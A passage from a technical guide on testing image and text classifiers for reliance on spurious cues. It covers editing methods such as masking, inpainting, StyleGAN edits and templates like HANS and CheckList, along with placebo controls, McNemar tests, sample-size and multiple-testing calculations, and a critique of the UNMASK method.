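A newer model can also start relying on a spurious cue when a developer adapts it. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on spurious cues, including 50 from Spurious ImageNet. CLIP was more robust when it compared images with class names than when the researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal representation of the images. A hospital that trains its own classifier on top of a general-purpose model should therefore test the finished classifier, even if someone else has already tested the model.

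### Masking, pasting and recolouring

Covering a cue leaves every pixel outside the covered area unchanged, which suits cues with clear borders, such as the "urgent" stamp. But a black rectangle is itself unusual and can add information as well as remove it, as with the blacked-out digit that may look like a 1. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that when a tester covers the class object to make cue-only inputs, a mask that follows the object's outline leaves its shape visible, while a rectangle large enough to hide the shape can also hide much of the scene. The tester can try several fillings, such as black, grey and a blurred copy of the surroundings, and distrust a result that appears with only one.

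Inpainting avoids leaving an obvious patch where an object was removed, because a model fills the gap with plausible background. *Corner Cases* (2025) used it to remove the main object from ImageNet pictures, then tested a standard network, ConvNeXt, on the results. For some classes, including snorkel, volleyball and geyser, the network still often predicted the missing object's class. The paper then made conflict inputs by pasting objects from other classes onto the backgrounds from those classes.

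Deleting a word can also change a model's answer because the text no longer reads normally, even if the word itself did not matter. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted or shuffled words in a task where language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the damaged text biased the models towards a single label.

Pasting lets the tester combine any object with any background, in any number, as in the Waterbirds dataset, but it leaves edges, lighting and scale uncontrolled. If the tester compares birds pasted onto the wrong background with untouched photographs of birds on the right one, the classifier may be responding to the pasted edges rather than the background. Both groups should therefore consist of pasted images. Pasting a small mark, such as a watermark or a hospital's metal token, is easy and changes little else in the image. The tester can also swap textures,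 for example by using style transfer to give a cat the skin of an elephant.

Ordinary image processing is enough to change an image's colour, contrast or sharpness. Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions and suspected that it treated a red background as a sign of a harmless lesion. When they added red to the images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 3 percentage points, so a tester should measure accuracy on each class separately.

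That edit could also have changed a core feature, because adding red to the whole image reddens the lesion too. Some melanomas are red, so redness within the lesion can be real evidence of cancer. But that evidence should have moved the classifier's prediction towards melanoma, and the prediction moved away from it, so the redder lesion does not explain the result.

### Editing with a generative model

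Cues such as a person's age affect many parts of a picture, so a tester cannot easily cut them out or paste them in. A generative model can change such a cue and redraw the rest of the picture to fit. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, a tool that makes these edits automatically without a list of suspected cues.

DETECT uses StyleGAN, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images. StyleGAN builds an image in layers, and each layer has many adjustable values called channels. Early layers mainly set pose and shape, and later ones texture and lighting. Ideally, each channel controls one recognisable attribute, such as eyebrow height. The generator had 9,088 channels. To test a classifier that detects glasses, DETECT works as follows:

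1. It generates a random face and records the classifier's raw score for "glasses", before conversion to a probability.
2. It estimates how sensitive the score is to each channel by calculating gradients through the classifier and the generator. It keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each early and middle layer and the top five in each of the finest layers.
3. It changes one channel at a time by a fixed step, in the direction that should lower the score. If the score moves by more than 40% of its original size, it keeps the channel for the next step.
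4. It shows a vision-language model the original image, the edited one and a mask of the differences, and asks whether the glasses changed. A majority vote over several images decides whether the channel is relevant to the task. If not, DETECT calls it spurious.
5. For relevant channels, it searches for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, and the vision-language model labels the new image.

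The gradients in step 2 require white-box access. Chen and colleagues also tried a black-box version, which changes each channel slightly and records the score. It submits 9,088 images for each starting face and takes about 140 seconds instead of 6. It was also less effective: changing the channels it selected lowered the score by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.58 for the best gradient method.

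The researchers ran DETECT on two glasses classifiers. One was a ResNet-50 with all its layers trained on celebrity portraits, which had 99.7% test accuracy. The other, SWAG, was a small classifier trained on top of a fixed pretrained network, and it scored 99.2%. They counted the edited images that moved the score past the threshold, using only channels that had done so for more than one image. The edit had changed the glasses in 329 of 415 images (79%) for the ResNet-50, but in 55 of 168 (33%) for SWAG. The other edits for the ResNet-50 included changes to frame style, eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG responded to face width, lighting and exposure.

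The counts by channel support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. For SWAG, the researchers list 39 relevant channels and 56 spurious ones out of 60, so at least 35 channels appear in both groups, even though a majority vote should have put each channel in only one.

Their definition of a spurious feature is also weak. A feature irrelevant to the task counts as spurious if there is at least one pair of inputs, *x* and *x′*, that differ only in that feature and satisfy:

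|F(*x′*) − F(*x*)| > τ

Here F is the classifier's raw score and τ is the threshold. One pair is enough to count a feature as spurious, so testing more pairs can only lengthen the list of spurious features. Suppose changing a harmless feature moves the score past the threshold in 1% of pairs. If the tester tries it on 88 faces, the number DETECT started from, the chance of at least one such pair is 1 − 0.99⁸⁸, or 59%. Requiring two pairs, as Chen and colleagues did when they counted channels, lowers the chance to 22%, but with a few hundred more faces, finding two would be close to certain.

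Passing the threshold also does not necessarily change the classifier's decision. A 40% drop in the raw score from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the probability from 62% to 57%, and a 40% drop from 10 to 6 lowers it from 99.995% to 99.75%. In both cases the classifier still detects glasses, although the feature is close to counting as spurious.

It is also hard to make two images that differ in only one feature. Chen and colleagues edited these channels because they separate attributes better than another part of StyleGAN (a score of 0.75 compared with 0.54), but they acknowledge that the separation is imperfect. An edit to the eyebrows may also alter the frames or their shadow. A better definition would use many image pairs and compare how often the edit moves the classifier's score with how often an equal change to randomly chosen channels does. DETECT's results are better treated as candidates for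 that test.

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use other classifiers to find out what an edit has changed. Their method starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. They adjust those numbers in the direction that lowers the score of the classifier under test, known as the base classifier, usually until it has dropped by 0.6. Then they give the rebuilt image, before and after the change, to classifiers for other attributes and calculate:

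relative change = change in the other classifier's output ÷ change in the base classifier's output

If an edit lowers a "pointy nose" classifier's output from 0.9 to 0.3 and an "arched eyebrows" classifier's output from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A value near 0 means the second classifier's output hardly changed, and a negative value means it moved in the opposite direction.

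Correlation was again a poor guide to reliance in face classifiers. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in both the training labels and the predictions, but the relative change between them was low. The relative change was high for pointy noses and smiling, which were only weakly correlated.

To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a "smiling" classifier with a known bias by adding 0.3 times the eyebrow classifier's output to its score. In one example, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, so the method clearly detected the bias. But 0.97 doesn't measure the size of the bias, because the biased score includes only 0.3 times the eyebrow output. The eyebrow output therefore caused 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29%, of the drop in the score, and the smile caused the rest.

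The other classifiers may also rely on spurious features. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both respond to beaches. Editing the beach changes both outputs, which could make the cow classifier appear to rely on chickens. The autoencoder also limits which cues the method can find. Their autoencoder for Waterbirds had difficulty changing features, so a low relative change there could mean that the edit failed.

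The paper describes the method as suitable for black-box classifiers because it does not need the training data, but the method does need the base classifier's gradients. Someone with only black-box access could edit the images using a similar open model and submit them to the deployed classifier, but might miss cues that only the deployed classifier uses.

### Templates and minimal edits for text

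A template is a sentence with gaps to fill from lists of words. It lets the tester control vocabulary and structure exactly, and it can produce thousands of inputs of a kind that is rare in ordinary text. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used templates to build HANS, a test set for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models answered "follows" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. MNLI, the usual training set, had 2,158 examples that supported this rule and only 261 that contradicted it. One HANS item pairs "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor", which has the same content words but does not follow from the first sentence.

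HANS covers three versions of the rule. For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 items from each template. Both groups are needed because a model that found the sentences too hard would do badly on both. All four models they tested were nearly always right when the rule worked, but mostly scored below 10% when it failed, where guessing would give 50%.

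The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations in advance. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject an item for describing something absurd. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each grammatical pattern the items required.

Later tests found the same weakness in fine-tuned models. *UNMASK* reports that an ordinary BERT model scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on HANS items where the word-overlap rule fails. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned baseline models answered "follows" for 94.7% of HANS items, although that is correct for only half of them.

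Items from one template have much in common, so a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand independent items would. BERT scored 39% on one HANS template and 0% on another that tested the same rule. A published template set can also become less useful if developers train on similar examples. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. But when they left out some sentence types, BERT scored 0% on one of the omitted types. A tester should therefore write several templates for each cue and keep some of them private.

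CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed, turned template testing into a general procedure. The tester lists abilities the task needs, such as handling negation or names, and tries to write three kinds of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
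- A directional test makes a change that should move the output a particular way or not at all. For example, adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive.

The first kind can include conflict inputs. For example, models that judge whether a text is positive or negative can be tested on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". "Awful" points to a negative label, but the whole sentence is positive or neutral. In November 2019, Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial models failed every item of this kind, and Google's failed 90.4%. As with "dreadful" in a film review, the models give "awful" too much weight, but the word is not a spurious feature.

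Invariance and directional tests can start from real text. The tester changes a word or two and compares the outputs, without needing to know the right label for the original. These minimal edits keep the variety of real inputs, which templates lack, and work better for finding out whether a cue matters in ordinary use. Templates are better when the cue and the right answer almost always appear together in real text.

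### Checking the finished inputs

People should first check the labels, ideally without knowing which cue is under test. Augustin and colleagues checked 3,800 of the images in which their detector had found no object. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. They also checked 137 apparent errors by one model on the older benchmark. The object was present in 25.5% of these, and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so nearly half of the apparent errors might have been faults in the benchmark.

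A difficult task may need expert labellers. Three linguists agreed with 97% of the HANS labels they checked, while paid online workers agreed with only 76%. The workers were about equally accurate whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, so their errors did not come from the word-overlap rule. For the X-rays, the hospital would need radiologists to confirm that both the original and the edited image show a collapsed lung.

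The tester also has to confirm that the intended feature changed. If inpainting leaves part of the drain visible, the classifier's output may stay the same, and the tester could wrongly conclude that drains don't affect it. People who have not seen the originals can mark whether each edited image contains a drain.

A different group can compare the images in each pair and list every other difference they see. Subtracting one image from the other shows where they differ, but not whether the difference matters. Some differences will still go unnoticed, as magnet strength did in the breast scans.

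A placebo edit helps with these hidden differences. It is an edit of the same kind and size that leaves the suspected feature alone, so if the classifier responds to it just as often, the suspected feature is probably not the reason. These are possible placebos for the methods above:

| Test edit | Placebo edit |
|---|---|
| Cover the "urgent" stamp with a grey rectangle | Cover an equally large empty area near the edge |
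| Remove a chest drain by inpainting | Remove a heart-monitor wire of similar length by inpainting |
| Paste a land bird onto water | Paste the same bird onto a different land background |
| Change the generator channel for eyebrow height | Change a random channel in the same layer by the same step |
| Replace one city with another | Replace one neutral word with another |

Natural examples are unedited, so there is no edit for a control to imitate. The nearest equivalent is to compare images that match on the other known cues, such as X-rays with and without a drain, all taken on portable machines.

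Ribeiro and colleagues' results show why a placebo matters. Changing place names caused Google's model to fail 20.8% of tests, and replacing neutral words with other neutral words caused it to fail 16.2%. For Microsoft's model, the figures were 7.0% for place names and 9.4% for neutral words. Most of what looks like reliance on place names could therefore be general sensitivity to wording, although the comparison is rough because the two kinds of edit were not matched for size.

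## Measuring reliance and deciding whether it is real

The tester runs the classifier on both members of each matched pair and records the outputs. The tester then needs to measure how much the classifier relies on the cue and check whether chance or the editing itself could have produced the result.

### Four measures

Let *k* be the suspect class, meaning the class that was correlated with the cue in training. For the chest drain, *k* is "collapsed lung". Let *x* be an input without the cue, *x′* a copy with the cue added, and *p*ₖ(*x*) the probability that the classifier assigns to class *k*.

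The *accuracy gap* compares two groups of inputs:

accuracy gap = accuracy where the cue agrees with the right label − accuracy where it conflicts

*SpurLens* (2025) calculates a gap for vision-language models without editing any inputs. An object detector ranks natural images by how clearly they show a candidate cue, and the gap is the difference between the model's results on images with the cue and on images without it. Because the images are natural, the gap shows only a correlation, as *UNMASK* points out.

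The other three measures use matched pairs. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the edit changes the predicted class. The *mean change in class probability* over *n* pairs is:

mean change = (1/*n*) Σ [*p*ₖ(*x′*) − *p*ₖ(*x*)]

The *spurious score* is the chance that adding the cue moves an input from another class into the cue's class:

spurious score = P(prediction for *x′* is *k*, given that the prediction for *x* is not *k*)

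A flip rate doesn't show which way predictions change. If a cue moves 26 of 400 inputs into class *k* and 26 out of it, the flip rate is 13%, the same as for a cue that moves 52 in and none out. The first pattern could be general instability, while the second is what reliance on the cue would produce. The *net effect*, the number moved in minus the number moved out, divided by *n*, distinguishes the two. It can still miss a cue that pushes different kinds of input in opposite directions, so the tester should also calculate it for each true class.

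Measures based on the predicted class can also change much more than reliance does. In the earlier two-cue example, the weights were 2.20 on the core cue and 2.94 on the spurious one, and reversing the spurious cue changed the class every time. If the spurious cue's weight were 2.10, reversing it would never change the class, so the flip rate and the accuracy gap would both drop from 100% to 0%. The mean change in probability would drop only from 67 percentage points to 46.

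Changes in probability can also mislead, because probabilities hardly move when the classifier is already confident. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. A shift of that size lowers a probability of 50% to 38%, but one of 99% only to 98.4%. Most of the model's answers were far from the boundary, so swapping gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing the text. A tester who can see probabilities should therefore report the mean change in log-odds as well.

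The spurious score counts only inputs that start outside class *k*. It also depends on which inputs the tester picks, since blurred X-rays are easier to move into the class than clear ones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) introduced this version of the score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They treated a model as reliant above 0.85 and as normal below 0.1, which leaves a wide range in between.

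Other papers use the term "spurious score" for different quantities. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), it is the share of test inputs whose probability for the target class rises by more than a set threshold when the cue is added. Neuhaus and colleagues use it for their comparison of class images with images that contain only the cue, where a high score means little reliance. Anyone comparing published scores has to check each paper's definition first.

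### A calculation with 400 matched pairs

Suppose the hospital takes 400 X-rays without a chest drain and pastes a drain into a copy of each. As a placebo, it pastes a heart-monitor wire of similar length into a second copy. The classifier labels 100 of the originals "collapsed lung" and the other 300 "no collapsed lung". These are invented results:

| | Drain added | Wire added |
|---|---|---|
| Moved into "collapsed lung" | 46 | 9 |
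| Moved out of it | 6 | 7 |
| Flip rate | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Spurious score | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| Net effect (percentage points) | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| 95% interval for the net effect | 6.6 to 13.4 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| McNemar's statistic | 30.8 | 0.25 |

The spurious score for the drain is 46/300, because only 300 images could move in. For the net effect, let *b* be the number moved in and *c* the number moved out:

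net effect = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = (46 − 6)/400 = 0.100

The standard error follows from the variance of a difference between paired proportions, which *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* sets out:

standard error = √{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*} = √[(0.130 − 0.010)/400] = 0.0173

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, giving 10.0 ± 3.4 percentage points. This simple interval can be too narrow when the difference is close to zero (CBU statistics Wiki, *Confidence interval for paired binomial proportions*), so a method based on Wilson's interval is safer in that case.

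McNemar's test answers a narrower question: could the edit have had no consistent direction? If so, each flipped pair would be as likely to move in as out, like the toss of a fair coin. The pairs that did not flip carry no information about direction, so the statistic uses only the 52 that did:

McNemar's statistic = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 40²/52 = 30.8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With no real effect, a value of 30.8 or more would occur about 3 times in 100 million.

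When few pairs flip, the version of the test matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The standard formula above had a false-positive rate over 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never over 5.4%. The exact test, which adds up binomial probabilities, is traditionally recommended for small samples. It was far too cautious, with an average false-positive rate of 2%. A compromise called the mid-*p* test counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, and it detected real effects almost as often as the standard formula.

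If five pairs flip, all in the same direction, the exact test gives *p* = 0.063 and the mid-*p* test gives 0.031. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test or the continuity-corrected version that many textbooks recommend.

### Comparing the cue with the placebo

The drain's effect is significant and the wire's is not, but this does not show that the two effects differ. Suppose the drain had moved 20 images in and 8 out, and the wire 18 in and 9 out. The drain's effect would be significant (*p* = 0.023) and the wire's would not (*p* = 0.083), although their net effects would differ by only three images in 400.

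The tester should test the difference between the drain and the wire directly. Because the hospital made both edits to the same originals, it can pair each X-ray's drain copy with its wire copy and ignore the original. In the invented results, the classifier gives "collapsed lung" for 38 more drain copies than wire copies, a difference of 9.5 points. The interval around that difference depends on how many images change label under both edits. If none do, the two copies disagree on 68 X-rays, and the interval is 5.6 to 13.4. If instead the drain also changed five of the nine images that the wire changed to "collapsed lung", and three of the seven that the wire changed from it, the copies disagree on 52 X-rays, 45 one way and 7 the other. The interval is then 6.1 to 12.9, and the McNemar statistic is 27.8. Either way, the classifier responds to the drain far more than to an added line of similar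 length.

This comparison can overturn a result. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender unchanged, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Without the second figure, a tester might have reported that gender affects one diagnosis in seven.

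They then repeated an earlier study in which two Llama models read 100 written cases and answered triage questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. That study had concluded that the models were sensitive to gender and to writing style. Yang and colleagues compared the effect of each edit to the cases with that of a paraphrase that changed the same share of the text. Of 120 tests, 5 were significant, none of them for gender edits. All 5 were for the smaller model and an edit that added expressive words such as "really".

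It mattered that the paraphrase changed as much text as the edit it was compared with. For two of the three questions, the flip rate rose from 5–6% when the paraphrase changed 5% of the text to 13–14% when it changed 60%. Resubmitting the unchanged text shows how much the model's answers vary by chance, but it was not a sufficient control. The edit had more effect than chance variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and 12 of those 14 did not pass the comparison with a paraphrase.

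These results do not show that the models ignored gender, because tests with 100 cases could easily have missed a modest effect. Some paraphrases may also have changed the medical meaning, which would make the placebo's effect too large and the comparison too strict. Yang and colleagues checked that the method detects a strong effect. When they asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's, far more than a paraphrase did.

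Flip rates were also among the weakest measures in their simulations. Measures that compare the full output probabilities for each pair detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. Some deployed classifiers return only a label, though, so testers need more pairs for them.

### How many pairs to test

The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect worth finding and on how many pairs will flip. Connor's 1987 formula, which the *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses, is:

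*n* = [1.96√*f* + 0.84√(*f* − *d*²)]²/*d*²

*f* is the expected flip rate and *d* is the net effect. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With a flip rate of 13%, the hospital would need 100 pairs to detect a net effect of 10 points, 406 for 5 points and 2,549 for 2 points. It needs more pairs when flips go in both directions. If only 5% of pairs flipped, all in the same direction, 155 pairs would be enough to detect a 5-point effect. To plan a comparison with a placebo, the tester uses the same formula, with *f* as the share of inputs on which the two edited copies disagree.

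The tester can estimate *f* from a small pilot. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation for designs that no formula fits. The tester assumes an effect, generates thousands of artificial datasets that contain it, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the result is significant.

A test that is too small also exaggerates the effects it finds. Suppose the true net effect is 5 points and 13 of 100 pairs flip. The result is significant only if at least 11 of the 13 go the same way, which means a net effect of at least 9 points. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore overstate the effect by at least 4 points. Card and colleagues found that small test sets made this a risk for several widely used language benchmarks.

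All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but X-rays of the same patient are not, and neither are sentences from the same template. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for such clusters, and the library *evalci* (2026) accounts for them by resampling whole clusters instead of single items. If the 400 X-rays came from 100 patients with four each, and results for the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be √(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.58 times as large. The interval for the drain would widen from 6.6–13.4 to about 4.6–15.4.

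### Testing many features

If a tester tries 20 features that the classifier ignores, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testers commonly use one of three corrections. Suppose the hospital tests five cues and gets *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.20.

- Bonferroni's method divides 5% by the number of tests, so the threshold is 0.01 and one cue passes.
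- Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Two cues pass. Like Bonferroni's, it limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, and it never passes fewer features.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest *p*-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/5, and passes that cue and all those with smaller values. The fourth value, 0.035, is below 0.04, so four cues pass. This method limits the expected share of false positives among the cues that pass.

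The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a first screen, since the tester will use new inputs to recheck the cues it flags. Holm's method suits the final results, especially if the developer will retrain or withdraw a classifier because of them. Whichever method the tester uses, the count must include every test run, as it does in *evalci*, not just those in the final write-up. Trying three measures on one cue counts as three tests.

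A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter, since with enough pairs even a net effect of half a point is significant. The tester should decide before the test how large an effect would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies above that minimum. If the hospital had set the minimum at 3 points, the drain's effect would count as large enough to matter, because the lower end of its interval is 6.6.

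### UNMASK: from proposed patterns to tested features

*UNMASK*, by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, includes the screen mentioned in earlier sections, but its full method runs from finding candidate features to repairing the classifier. Its main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

The search starts with 5,000 training examples, divided equally among the three labels. The language model GPT-4o reads them in batches of 40, without the labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch, such as the two sentences sharing more than two words. It must write each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it doesn't. Removing faulty patterns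 and near-duplicates reduces the 625 candidates to 172.

The next stage tested whether each rule was associated with a label, using the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the rule's pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For one pattern, 83% of matching examples were contradictions, or odds of about 5 to 1. Without the pattern, the odds were about 1 to 2, so the odds ratio was 10. Each rule had to reach an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all rule–label pairs. It then had to meet both requirements again on the 30% of examples held back from the first test. The researchers dropped rules that were too common or predicted the label too poorly, grouped overlapping ones, ranked what remained by odds ratio, coverage and precision together, and kept ten.

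All ten passed the screen for both models, BERT and RoBERTa. For each pattern, GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove it without changing the correct answer. The researchers used the rule itself to confirm that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new version without seeing the intended label. A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by at least 3 percentage points on average, with *p* below 0.01. The researchers trained each model with three random seeds, and the verdicts were the same for all three.

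| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Follows | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Follows | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
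| Only one sentence has "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | Contradicts | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
| Second sentence has a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| Both have absolute words, but only one has a negative one | Contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| First has "there", "was", "is" or "are"; second has "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| First has "and", "but" or "however"; second has "never" or "always" | Contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
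| First has "always", "all" or "every"; second has "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The researchers did not correct this last stage for multiple tests, but applying Holm's method at the 5% level to the *p*-values they report for one seed of each model leaves the same nine and six patterns significant.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models. It is a weak example of correlation without use, though Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as one. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than removing two of the patterns that passed, but only 27 pairs were available and the result was not significant (*p* = 0.11). They report a power of 34%, which matches a 5% threshold. At the 1% threshold they used, the power would be roughly one in seven. Card and colleagues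 also advise against calculating power from the observed effect, as this figure does. If the true effect were as large as the observed one, the test would need about 120 pairs. The safer conclusion is that the test was inconclusive about whether BERT uses the pattern. Even the odds ratio of 10 is uncertain, because the reported percentages imply that it is based on about six held-out examples.

The study also had no control edit that changed the text but kept the pattern. The originals were training examples that already had the associated label, so the models were probably confident about most of them, and almost any disruptive rewrite could have lowered that confidence. The three largest effects were for word-overlap patterns, which a small edit can rarely remove. An equally large rewrite that kept the overlap would show how much of the 11 to 15 points came from the rewriting. For word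 overlap, at least, the HANS results described earlier are independent evidence that BERT relies on it.

Comparing the two models partly substitutes for a placebo. Both received the same edited sentences, and for the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's probability fell by less than 3 points. If the edits had damaged the text or changed the right answer, RoBERTa's probability should have fallen further, unless RoBERTa is less sensitive to rewording.

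A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits, 50 from MNLI and 50 from a dataset of online comments. The edits removed the pattern in 98 cases and left the correct label unchanged in 94. For MNLI, the label was unchanged in 45 of the 50. The other five were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which softens a contradiction. Errors like these can matter when the measured effects are small. If one edit in ten changed the correct label, and the model's probability for the old label fell by 60 points each time, those edits alone would lower the average by 6 points.

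#### When the words are the evidence

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to film reviews, which a classifier labels as positive or negative. The search again found patterns with high odds ratios, averaging about 5, but they were words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Five patterns in one dataset and eight in another had enough examples to test, and none passed. Removing them changed BERT's probability by an average of 0.3 points in the first dataset and 0.7 in the second.

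This result suggests that BERT did not depend on any of these particular word lists. It may still use sentiment words, because the edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so the rest of the text still expressed it and BERT could follow that. The result is also some evidence that rewriting alone need not lower a model's confidence much, although reviews contain more repeated evidence than MNLI's short sentences do. The researchers ran this test with only one model and one seed.

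The results for detecting toxic online comments were very different. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, and in one run removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points. Six patterns contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, which are plainly spurious. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are real evidence of toxicity, so at most the model gives them too much weight.

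These effects are also hard to attribute to single patterns. When several patterns occurred in one text, GPT-4o removed them together, and the whole change was counted as the effect of each one. In one MNLI example about temples in Nepal, a single rewrite removed four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured effect as an upper bound on that pattern's contribution, which holds as long as none of the other patterns had the opposite effect. When they removed one pattern at a time from the comments, the effect of interjections on BERT was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.068).

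The other main limit they give is that the method finds only features that someone can write as a rule. Topic, tone and style are hard to express in a line of code, so if a classifier relied on one of them, the search would miss it.

#### Repairing the classifier

The rules can also help repair the classifier, because they sort the training data into groups without human labelling. For MNLI, the best results came from training the main model alongside a simple one that sees only the patterns, so that the main model gains less from learning them. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

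A different method, retraining only the final layer on equal-sized groups, worked best for the comments. It raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with hand-labelled groups, but it made BERT worse on MNLI. Repairing the film-review classifier for patterns it did not use brought no benefit on ordinary reviews, where accuracy went from 92.1% to 91.9%.

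The researchers also repeated the edit test on BERT models repaired with four of the methods. The average effect of removing a pattern had fallen by 52% to 62%, so a good part of the reliance remained.

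## Ruling out other explanations of a result

When a classifier follows a cue on edited images, the tester wants to conclude that it also relies on the cue on ordinary ones. A significant result is not enough for that. It shows that the edit had an effect, but most edits change more than the suspected feature, and a classifier may treat strange images differently from ordinary ones. Five other explanations are common:

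- The edit left traces, such as a black patch or a pasted edge, and the classifier responded to those.
- The edit made the cue larger, sharper or more widespread than it is in ordinary images.
- The edit changed other features along with the cue.
- The edited image has no clear right answer, so the classifier's choice isn't really an error.
- The image is so unfamiliar that the classifier would have behaved erratically whichever feature the tester had changed.

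All five come up in a dispute over whether image classifiers rely on texture, which began in 2018 and is still unsettled.

### The 2018 texture experiment

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) examines whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture. CNNs, which slide small filters across an image, were the standard image classifiers at the time. The researchers first tested images with little or no texture, such as silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but a network trained on photographs may fail on a drawing just because it has never seen one. The researchers therefore built conflict inputs that look more like photographs.

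The researchers began with 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the four networks under test classified correctly. The pictures covered 16 categories, such as cat, clock and bottle. A texture could be an animal's fur or, for a manufactured object, many copies side by side. The researchers then used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the local patterns of another, to make five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. This produced 1,280 images. In 80 of them the shape and texture came from the same category, and in the other 1,200 they conflicted. Ten people saw the images briefly and chose one of the 16 categories for each. The researchers mapped the networks' predictions onto the same categories.

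The result for each network or person is a ratio:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

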